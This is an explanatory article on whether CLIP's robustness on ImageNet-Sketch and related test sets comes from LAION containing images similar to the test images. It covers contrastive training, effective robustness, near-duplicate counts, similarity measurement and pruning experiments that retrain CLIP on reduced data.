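# Pruning LAION of images similar to ImageNet test sets to check CLIP's robustness

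## CLIP, LAION and the ImageNet test sets

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a way of training image-recognition models on images and their captions from the web. Before then, most such models were trained on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million images that human labellers sorted into 1,000 classes. ImageNet-trained models typically lose much of their accuracy when tested on sketches, paintings or objects at odd angles, while CLIP models lose far less.

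One suspected reason is that the web data already contain images very like the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by deleting such images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and training CLIP from scratch on the rest. The new model lost some accuracy on sketches and artwork but kept most of it. Its design was one of the smaller ones in OpenAI's 2021 series and is very small by 2026 standards.

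### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two embeddings are, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

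Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together, starting from random weights. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs (32,768 in OpenAI's runs) and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which makes N × N scores. Only N of those scores belong to pairs that really occurred together. Training raises these and lowers the other N² − N. For image i the penalty is

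−ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity of image i to caption j, and τ is a scale factor that training also adjusts. The penalty is small when an image's own caption scores far above every other caption in the batch. A second penalty runs the other way, from each caption to all the images, and the total is the average of the two. Class labels never enter. OpenAI had first tried to make the model predict each caption word by word, and gave that up because it was slow; picking out the right caption is an easier task, and models learned to recognise ImageNet's classes from it several times faster.

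CLIP uses the same matching to classify images. The user writes a short description of each class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the image, and CLIP picks the class whose description is closest to the image. This is zero-shot classification, which means labelling a benchmark's images without training on the benchmark's labels. The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy considerably. For example, ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the template above, and another 3.5 by averaging 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained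 on the labelled ImageNet images.

The "zero" in "zero-shot" refers only to the benchmark's labels and doesn't limit what the model has seen. Before being tested on sketches, a CLIP model may have trained on thousands of captioned dog sketches, possibly including the test sketches themselves.

### From LAION-400M to LAION-200M

OpenAI built CLIP's training set of 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that matched any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. It never released the dataset, so outsiders cannot search it for sketches or delete some and retrain. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most replications use open web data instead, most commonly the LAION collections.

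Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) assembled LAION-400M, the version of LAION that matters here, as a community project. From Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they extracted every image tag with alt-text, the short description a page's author attaches to an image. They dropped pairs with text shorter than five characters or images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and removed repeats by comparing web addresses and alt-texts. They then ran CLIP on the remaining pairs and kept those whose image and text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples. This left 413 million pairs, so every model trained on LAION-400M learns from pairs that an earlier CLIP model scored as matching.

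The LAION team published web addresses, captions and embeddings, and left users to download the images. Some of these addresses stop working over time, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues ended up with 377 million images.

Many of these images are repeats of one another. Online shops, for instance, show the same product photograph with different margins or crops, and a filter that compares web addresses misses these copies. In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) devised a method for finding such near-copies without using the captions. They embed every image with a CLIP image encoder and sort the embeddings into 50,000 clusters, which cuts the number of comparisons some 40,000-fold. Within each cluster they compute the cosine similarity of every pair of images and count the pair as duplicates if the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. They keep one image from each group of duplicates.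 In the data they studied, one cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon.

Abbas and colleagues ran their main test on LAION-440M, a filtered selection from a later and larger LAION release. After they removed half of the data, their CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.74% to 68.27%, and its average accuracy over six shifted test sets barely changed (55.94% to 55.87%). These figures do not automatically apply to LAION-400M, but a further run on the 233 million LAION-400M images that the team could still download gave similar results.

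Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote their own version of the deduplication method and applied it to their download. The 199.8 million images that remained, called LAION-200M, were the starting point of their experiments. They shrank the data because they needed many training runs, and each took several days on eight A100 graphics processors. On each of six test sets, a CLIP model trained on LAION-200M came within one percentage point of one trained on LAION-400M. Deduplication compares LAION images only with each other, not with the test sets. If LAION held five copies of a sketch that also appears in a test set, deduplication would remove up to four and leave at least one.

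### Six test sets built around ImageNet

The six test sets all draw their classes from ImageNet, and most change something about the images. The accuracies in the table come from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with a zero-shot CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

| Test set | Images | What changes relative to ImageNet's training images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
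|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 50,000 | Nothing by design; ImageNet's own validation images | 77.2% | 62.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 65.6% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | Black-and-white sketches | 27.6% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | Renditions of 200 classes: paintings, cartoons, toys and the like | 39.8% | 73.5% |
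| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | Photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 4.5% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | Everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 36.6% | 43.9% |

CLIP trails by 14 points on ImageNet's validation images. It leads by 22 points on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch and by 34 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, which are drawn, painted, printed or otherwise stylised depictions with simplified or flat texture. The two test sets overlap in style, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats the content of ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of ImageNet-R's.

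ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, selected from a large number of labelled images downloaded from Flickr and other sites. ResNet-101 has nearly the same design, so its 4.5% in the ImageNet-A row partly reflects this selection, and the comparison with CLIP is uneven.

ImageNet-V2 shows how sensitive these models are even when the style of the images doesn't change. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues went back to Flickr for photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as ImageNet's and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. The researchers attributed the loss to slightly harder images, because the models' ranking hardly changed.

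All these designs use ImageNet as their reference point. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, collected 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes to test ImageNet-trained models on a domain (a group of images that share a visual style) they had not learned from. Such a test set is called out-of-distribution, or OOD, because it is unlike the training data. But whether a test set is OOD depends on the training data. A pencil drawing of a dog is unusual in ImageNet, which consists mainly of photographs, but LAION samples the web, where drawings are common. Wang and colleagues also found their sketches through image search, so the same files could easily turn up in Common Crawl, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did find exact copies of some test images in LAION-400M.

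### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on shifted images too. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues found a roughly linear relation, in which accuracy on the new images is about 1.11 times accuracy on the original ones, minus 20.2 points. A model that scores 80% on the original set should score about 69% on ImageNet-V2.

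Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this regularity into a yardstick. They fitted a line to ImageNet-trained models that had no special robustness training, and defined a model's effective robustness as its distance above that line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary ImageNet, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and the function β predicts acc₂ from acc₁. They fitted the line after converting each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

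Suppose, as an invented example, that for ImageNet-trained models, moving from photographs to sketches divides the odds of a right answer by six. Model A gets 75% on photographs (odds of 3 to 1), so the line gives odds of 1 to 2 on sketches, or 33%. If it gets 50% on sketches, its effective robustness is about 17 points. Model B gets 90% on photographs (9 to 1), so the line gives 1.5 to 1 on sketches, or 60%. If it gets exactly 60%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats model A on both kinds of image.

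In the table, CLIP has lower accuracy than ResNet-101 on ordinary ImageNet but scores 22 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. Provided ResNet-101 sits near the line, CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch is more than 22 points, because the line predicts a lower sketch score for a model with lower ImageNet accuracy. On a set of seven natural shifts, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. No model in Taori and colleagues' testbed of 204 had shrunk it nearly as much. They had looked at new architectures, data augmentation and training against deliberately perturbed images, but only a larger and more varied training set helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help.

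A weakness of effective robustness is that it uses ImageNet accuracy as every model's ordinary accuracy, whatever the model trained on. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr images. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the ordinary test set was drawn from YFCC. Shi and colleagues then predicted shifted accuracy from both ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on images held out from the other training collection. With this method, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero for small CLIP models trained on up to 15 million LAION pairs.

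That result doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but it makes that accuracy unsurprising, because it is about what one would expect from a model that does well on LAION's own mix of images. This fits the suspicion that the test sets are not very different from LAION. It also fits the possibility that CLIP learned something general from LAION's variety, which would help it do well on both kinds of test.

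### What Fang and colleagues settled

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, any of which might have produced its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) listed five candidates in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*: the size of the training set, the distribution it comes from, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss (the matching penalty described above). They ruled out size because earlier evidence showed that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy along the same line, leaving effective robustness unchanged.

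To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags. On this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, they trained a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier on the labels. For most of the shifted test sets, the two models showed the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted set. Neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

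Half a million captions may be too few to show any benefit from language, so Fang and colleagues tried starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They also ran the reverse test, removing most of the language from data on which CLIP does become robust. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They first trained an image encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give altered copies of one image similar embeddings. Then they fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

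Prompts and the loss contributed little to CLIP's robustness. Across more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, including templates of random words, any gain in effective robustness came from a loss of ordinary accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images also showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Their models were far less accurate than OpenAI's, so the evidence against captions as the source of robustness is weaker at full scale, but all the experiments support the same conclusion.

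The training distribution has many properties, though, and replacing ImageNet with YFCC or LAION changes many of them at once. The new data cover more subjects and visual styles, may contain more examples close to any given image, and may be closer to the test sets. Fang and colleagues swapped whole datasets, so their results cannot separate the effects of these properties.

If the variety of LAION's images explains CLIP's scores, CLIP has learned to recognise objects in a way that carries over to new styles, and it should cope with styles that are rare on the web. If similarity to the test sets explains them, a high score on ImageNet-Sketch mostly reflects the many similar sketches in LAION, an advantage that ImageNet-trained models did not have. Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to test whether CLIP does well because LAION contains images very like the test images, by deliberately changing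 the training data.

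## Measuring how similar training images are to test images

Deleting the LAION images that resemble a test set requires a number for how much two images resemble each other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues embedded both images with a CLIP image encoder called ViT-B/16+ and took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which they called perceptual similarity. This encoder served only as a measuring instrument. The CLIP models that they trained and tested had a cheaper design, ViT-B/32. (Both are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and process the patches together.)

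The measure is meant to reflect both content and style, so a pencil drawing of a dog should score higher against another pencil drawing of a dog than against a photograph of one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared sketches with their closest LAION images at several levels of similarity and found that the scores matched how alike the pairs looked. They also cited earlier work in which CLIP similarity agreed well with human judgements. The measure does not use captions, so two copies of a violin drawing have a similarity of 1 even if one caption reads "violin" and the other "free delivery".

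### Nearest neighbours in both directions

To compare whole datasets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the closest match. Let D be a training set, T a test set, and s(t, x) the perceptual similarity of test image t and training image x. Each test image and each training image then has a nearest-neighbour similarity:

s_test(t) = max of s(t, x) over all training images x in D

s_train(x) = max of s(t, x) over all test images t in T

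The value s_test(t) measures how close the training set comes to test image t, so it is the value to compare with CLIP's accuracy on t. The value s_train(x) measures how close training image x comes to the test set, so it is used to rank training images for deletion.

As an invented example, take a test set with a sketch of a dog and a sketch of a violin, and a training set of three images:

| Training image | Similarity to dog sketch | Similarity to violin sketch | s_train |
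|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog sketch | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Dog photograph | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Violin photograph | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The test sketch of the dog has s_test = 0.9, and the test image of the violin has s_test = 0.5. Deleting the training image with the highest s_train, the other dog sketch, lowers the dog's s_test to 0.6 and leaves the violin's unchanged.

Both formulas take a maximum, so they ignore how many close matches a test image has. A test sketch with one close match in LAION gets the same value as a sketch with a thousand equally close matches, although a model would probably learn more from the thousand.

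### Copies and near-copies

The most worrying kind of similarity is sample contamination, where the training data contains copies or near-copies of test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a test image as near-duplicated if some training image lay within a distance of 0.05 in the embedding space (a cosine similarity above 0.95). They took this cut-off from the deduplication work of Abbas and colleagues. The table gives their counts and the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is in LAION rather than in ImageNet's training set, ImageNet-Train.

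| Test set | Near-duplicated in ImageNet-Train | Near-duplicated in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour in LAION-400M | Nearest neighbour in LAION-200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 1,336 | 70 | 16.80% | 14.88% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 | 1,553 | 97.94% | 97.45% |
| ImageNet-R | 104 | 297 | 87.88% | 86.74% |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 5 | 47.39% | 45.53% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10 | 24 | 38.95% | 35.48% |
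| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 | 63.24% | 61.62% |

About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-copy in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet-Train. For ImageNet-Val, 2.7% of images have a near-copy in ImageNet-Train and 0.14% have one in LAION. An ImageNet-trained classifier therefore gets nearly as much help from near-copies on ImageNet-Val as CLIP gets on ImageNet-Sketch.

There are too few copies to explain CLIP's scores. If CLIP got all 1,553 duplicated sketches right, and only because of the copies, they would account for only 3.1 percentage points of its 49.4% accuracy. The real contribution is probably smaller. CLIP's accuracy on the duplicated sketches is at most 69%, about 20 points above its average, and 20 extra points on 3.1% of the images raise the total by about 0.6 points. CLIP leads ResNet-101 by 22 points on this test set, so if similarity to the test set explains that lead,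 most of the effect must come from training images that are similar to test images but not copies of them.

The 0.95 cut-off does not reliably identify copies, though. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in a CLIP encoder but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They found many, and built a test from 150 of them, with questions such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, so the differences were easy to see. Some of the 1,553 near-duplicates may likewise be different pictures. The study does not show how many, because it used another CLIP encoder and selected pairs on which that encoder disagreed with DINOv2. Some of these errors would matter little here, since a drawing of the same dog facing the other way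 could still help CLIP with the test sketch.

The right cut-off also depends on the encoder and the material. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calibrates the cut-off for text using 128,408 pairs of training texts and programming-contest problems. The share of true duplicates rose almost steadily with cosine similarity, and a practical cut-off lay between 0.5 and 0.6. That range doesn't carry over to images encoded with CLIP, but plotting the share of true duplicates against similarity for sketches and their LAION neighbours would show how much to trust the figure of 1,553.

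Methods that use no learned encoder make different mistakes. The pipeline behind *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, uses a perceptual hash. It turns each image grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, and records in 64 bits which of the coarsest patterns of light and dark are strong. Two images match if few of their bits differ. The hash can still match copies that have been resized, mildly recompressed or given small overlays, but it can miss copies that have been flipped, cropped or changed in colour. It also sometimes matches unrelated pictures with a similar layout, and could easily confuse two different objects drawn in the middle of a white page. A hash-based count of near-duplicates could therefore be much higher or lower than one based on CLIP.

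### Which training set lies closer

Nearly all ImageNet-Sketch images and most ImageNet-R images are more similar to LAION-400M than to ImageNet-Train, while five in six ImageNet-Val images are more similar to ImageNet-Train. This is consistent with CLIP's lead on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and its deficit on ImageNet-Val.

LAION's size accounts for much of this. Even the incomplete download that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used was almost 300 times as large as ImageNet-Train. If both collections were random samples of the same kind of image, the nearest neighbour would be in LAION for about 99.7% of test images, because LAION has more candidates. The figure for ImageNet-Sketch, 97.94%, is slightly lower, so it does not show that sketches make up a larger share of LAION than of ImageNet-Train. It does show that LAION contains closer matches to nearly all of these sketches, and a model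 can learn from a close match even if such matches are rare in the dataset. The 16.80% for ImageNet-Val is more surprising. ImageNet-Train contains the closest match to most validation images despite being so much smaller, because the same collection procedure produced both the training and validation sets.

These shares also don't measure how much closer the nearest neighbour in one training set is than the nearest in the other. For 63% of ObjectNet's images the nearest neighbour is in LAION, yet Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no marked difference when they plotted the whole distribution of nearest-neighbour similarities to each training set. The same held for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. LAION was clearly more similar overall only to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

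Deduplication hardly changed any of this. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-200M lowered the shares by between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

### Similarity and accuracy

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then grouped test images by their similarity to the closest LAION image, in steps of 0.05, and computed the accuracy of a LAION-trained CLIP model in each group. On all six test sets, accuracy rose with similarity. CLIP classified 35% of the sketches correctly where the similarity was 0.38, and up to 69% where it was close to 1.

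The pattern also appeared on datasets with classes other than ImageNet's. On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, CLIP had to label people wearing glasses as male or female. On Waterbirds, it had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background can be misleading.

CLIP misclassifies about three in ten sketches even when its training data contains a near-copy. On the sketches least similar to its training images, its accuracy is 35%, still above the 27.6% that ResNet-101 reaches on ImageNet-Sketch as a whole. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than their training data, but it suggests that CLIP can correctly classify some sketches that look like nothing in LAION.

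The correlation does not show that the similar images cause the higher accuracy. A tidy drawing of a banana is easier to recognise than an odd or cluttered one, and it also has more lookalikes on the web. Accuracy would therefore rise with similarity even if CLIP had learned nothing from the lookalikes. How common a class is could have the same effect. LAION has many pictures of dogs, so a dog sketch is likely to have a close neighbour, but CLIP has also trained on many other dog images, including photographs. Removing the few closest sketches might therefore have little effect on its accuracy.

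One could look for such effects by measuring accuracy on the same groups of sketches for a model that has never trained on LAION. If its accuracy also rose with similarity to LAION, the high-similarity sketches must be easier in themselves. A more direct test is to delete the similar images from LAION and retrain CLIP.

### Using CLIP to measure similarity for CLIP

The measurement may also be circular, because the encoder that measured similarity and the models under test are all CLIP models. If CLIP encoders in general handle a certain kind of drawing badly and place it in an odd part of the embedding space, such a drawing would have no close neighbours there, and CLIP would probably misclassify it too. Part of the correlation would then come from the encoder's weaknesses and not from the contents of LAION. The effect on pruning could be more serious. If the encoder misses resemblances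 that help CLIP learn, pruning leaves those images in the training data, and the retrained model's accuracy seems to depend less on similar images than it does.

In reply, Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated part of the measurement with a much larger CLIP encoder, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M. With each encoder, they ranked the test images by similarity to their nearest neighbour in ImageNet-Train. The rank correlation between the two encoders, which would be 1 if the orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.93 for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, 0.90 for ImageNet-R, 0.87 for ImageNet-Sketch, 0.86 for ImageNet-A and 0.80 for ObjectNet. The choice between these two encoders therefore makes little difference to the ranking. The researchers still said they could not guarantee that pruning had caught every highly similar image.

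This check is only partial, because both encoders are CLIP models and may make the same mistakes. It also covers only neighbours in ImageNet-Train, which is mostly photographs. The similarities to those neighbours set the level to which the researchers later pruned LAION, but the pruning depends just as much on how similar the test sketches are to LAION's own sketches, which the check left out.

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a CLIP encoder with an encoder trained using DINO, the image-only method from which DINOv2 developed. Both had the same architecture and were trained on the same 10 million images. With a simple classifier trained on top, they performed about equally well on ImageNet, at 65.8% and 66.4%. The researchers then looked for pairs of images whose similarity score was above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that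 scored high only in CLIP tended to show the same type of object or the same written words, often in different styles. Pairs that scored high only in DINO tended to share colours and style. Since the training images were the same, the difference must come from the training method, so other CLIP encoders may share it, and a bigger one would not necessarily remove it.

The evidence for the style half of this result is weaker and rests mostly on example pairs. For images of simple patterns such as grids and dots, the average similarity was nearly the same in DINO (0.478) and CLIP (0.497). For images of single letters and digits, the similarity between different symbols was clearly lower in CLIP (0.713) than in DINO (0.877).

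If CLIP similarity gives too little weight to style, it would overrate how closely a photograph of a violin resembles a sketch of one, and underrate how much better a LAION sketch matches it. Some stylistically close images would then not be pruned. But CLIP similarity must take some account of style. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val cover the same 1,000 classes, so if only the object counted, about the same share of each would have its nearest neighbour in LAION. Instead, the share is 98% for ImageNet-Sketch and 17% for ImageNet-Val.

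Other comparisons also find that CLIP and DINOv2 order images differently. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025), DINOv2 clearly separated certain groups of cat pictures from other cats, whereas CLIP placed some random cats closer to a group's average than the group's own members. Tong and colleagues tested ten CLIP-style models, the largest with about 5 billion parameters, on nine kinds of visual detail and found that larger models and more data helped with only two. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports better scores on the same test after further training of CLIP's image encoder, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues used standard encoders.

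Measuring similarity with CLIP still has some justification. The aim is to find which training images help a CLIP model, and CLIP may learn little from a resemblance that its encoders ignore. This justification is only partial, because a trained encoder can ignore features that were useful earlier in its training. Repeating the comparison with DINOv2, on LAION neighbours as well as ImageNet ones, would be a much stronger check than using a second CLIP encoder.

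### Similarity to training images or alignment with the label

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) asked whether similarity to LAION still predicts accuracy after a CLIP model is fine-tuned. They took a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, fine-tuned it on labelled images from several domains, and tested it on a held-out domain. PACS, one of their five datasets, has 9,991 images of seven classes, split into four domains: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. A model might be fine-tuned on the first three and tested on the sketches.

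For each test image, Teterwak and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. They found exact copies of some test images, but accuracy rose only slightly with similarity. On PACS, accuracy was 97.2% for test images with a similarity above 0.86 and 95.6% for those below. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four older collections, accuracy was higher on the less similar images (77.4% against 74.8%). The exception was TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, where accuracy was 60.6% above that threshold and 42.9% below. Accuracy on PACS is too high for any measure to have predicted much, but that doesn't explain the result on VLCS.

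Teterwak and colleagues had more success with a different quantity, which they call the AlignmentScore:

AlignmentScore(I, T) = cos(f_I(I), f_T(T))

Here f_I(I) is the embedding of test image I, and f_T(T) is the embedding of a text T that names the image's correct class, such as "A photo of a dog". Both embeddings come from the model before fine-tuning. Their Alignment Hypothesis is that accuracy after fine-tuning will be high if and only if this score is high. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, or above 0.4, where the class name often appeared as writing in the picture. They split the rest at 0.21 into poorly aligned and well-aligned images. The best single fine-tuning method, CLIPood, averaged 57.1% accuracy on the first group and 84.7% on the second.

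The AlignmentScore predicts accuracy partly because it is the same number that CLIP computes for the correct class in zero-shot classification. CLIP's prediction is right exactly when this number is higher than every other class's score. A high AlignmentScore therefore makes a right answer much more likely, though another class might still score higher. Accordingly, the model already scored 79.0% on the well-aligned images and 48.1% on the poorly aligned ones before fine-tuning, a slightly wider gap than CLIPood's.

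Fine-tuning changed few of the outcomes. On PACS, the zero-shot model and CLIPood were both right or both wrong on 97% of the well-aligned images and 93% of the poorly aligned ones. Using the AlignmentScore to predict the fine-tuned model's accuracy therefore largely means predicting that the original model's answers will stand. Teterwak and colleagues take this to show that current fine-tuning methods add little to what the model already had. They make no assumption about how the alignment arose, so their result cannot establish whether an image is well aligned because LAION contained a similar one.

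Alignment also partly measures how hard an image is for any model. Teterwak and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, which has no text encoder, as the starting point. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in several styles, accuracy was 87.4% on the images that CLIP aligned well and 58.9% on the others. Starting from CLIP, it was 90.7% and 60.0%. Even models trained on the test domain itself averaged 91.0% on well-aligned images and 75.8% on the others across the five datasets. In most of the datasets, the labelled object tended to be smaller in poorly aligned images. Wrong labels that survived the cleaning also contribute to the gap. In samples of images scoring between 0.15 and 0.20, which remained in the poorly aligned group, 12% of the labels in Office-Home and 23% in TerraIncognita were wrong.

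They explain the weak effect of image similarity by arguing that a similar training image helps only if the model learned the right thing from it, which depends on the caption. In support, they found a strong correlation on Office-Home between accuracy and similarity to the fine-tuning images, which are all labeled from the same list of classes as the test. LAION's captions, by contrast, may not name the object in the image. The number of similar images in LAION can therefore overstate how much they helped, since pruning by perceptual similarity deletes a violin sketch whether its caption mentions a violin or only the price of delivery. This does not contradict the correlation that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found, which was measured on other test sets and for CLIP without fine-tuning.

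## Removing the most similar or least similar images in bulk

CLIP is more accurate on sketches that have a close match in LAION, but those sketches may simply be easier. To find out whether the matches themselves help, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION-200M, trained new CLIP models on the rest and tested them on the same test images as before. Since the test images don't change, differences in accuracy must come from the training.

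### Near-, far- and random pruning

In their first experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues computed each LAION-200M image's similarity to the closest image in a test set (s_train) and sorted the images by it. Near-pruning removes the most similar images first, and far-pruning removes the least similar first. For comparison, they also removed images at random. Each method removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, leaving roughly 150, 100 or 50 million.

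They ranked the images by similarity to ImageNet-Sketch and, separately, to ImageNet-Val. For each ranking, they removed either the most similar or the least similar images, in three different amounts, which produced 12 datasets. Random pruning produced three more. They trained a ViT-B/32 CLIP model from scratch on each of the 15 datasets for 32 epochs (passes through the data). The dataset without the 50 million images most similar to ImageNet-Val later served as a control in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a study of how often concepts appear in training data.

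The random datasets are needed because training on fewer images usually lowers accuracy, whichever images are removed. The fixed number of passes lowers it further, since a model trained on 50 million images processes 1.6 billion images in total, counting repeats, while a model trained on LAION-200M processes 6.4 billion. Both effects are the same for datasets of equal size, so any difference in accuracy between models trained on them comes from which images the datasets contain.

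Removing the images most similar to a test set (near-pruning) lowered accuracy much faster than random pruning on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val. Removing the least similar images (far-pruning) had little effect until fewer than 100 million images remained. With the 100 million images least like ImageNet-Sketch removed, CLIP scored 50.21% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 48.61% for the model trained on all of LAION-200M. With the 100 million images least like ImageNet-Val removed, it scored 62.79% on ImageNet-Val, compared with 62.12%. Both far-pruned models had half as much data and half as much training as the LAION-200M model.

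Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tested the models on the other test sets. Near-pruning by either ranking lowered accuracy on all six. Removing the images nearest to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy more on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, while removing those nearest to ImageNet-Val lowered it more on ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

These results are evidence against the objection that sketches with close matches are merely easier. If the matches and other similar images did not help CLIP, removing them would lower its accuracy no more than removing the same number of images at random.

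### Digits as a check on image quality

The images near the test sets might still be better training material in general. LAION's quality is uneven, and an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph may be more likely to show one clear object and have a caption that names it. If so, near-pruning would remove LAION's best images and lower accuracy even on tasks unrelated to ImageNet.

To check this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the pruned models on two datasets very unlike ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). If the near images were better for everything, near-pruning should have lowered accuracy on digits too. In several cases, near-pruning instead raised accuracy and far-pruning lowered it. The researchers concluded that near-pruning harms performance only on ImageNet-like test sets.

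The reversal likely occurs because pictures of text and numbers are mostly far from ImageNet's images. Near-pruning would leave them as a larger share of the training data, while far-pruning would remove many of them.

The reversal did not appear in every case, and digits are a narrow test. Clear, well-captioned photographs could be the best material for learning to recognise objects of all kinds and still be of little use for reading numbers. A test on objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes would better check whether near-pruning does its damage only by removing generally good pictures of objects. The results on the six ImageNet test sets already count somewhat against that explanation, because it does not easily explain why pruning the images most similar to sketches hurts accuracy most on sketches, and likewise for photographs.

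### The same test on ImageNet

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet's own training set. They removed images based on their similarity to ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-Val, again measured with the CLIP encoder, and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the rest. Removing similar images again did more harm than removing dissimilar or random ones, but the choice of which images to remove generally mattered less than it did for CLIP.

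ResNet-18 probably has less accuracy to lose on sketches than CLIP, since even the much larger ResNet-101 misclassifies most of them. The researchers therefore also expressed each result as a share of the accuracy that the same kind of model reached without pruning, and by this measure pruning still affected CLIP more than ResNet-18.

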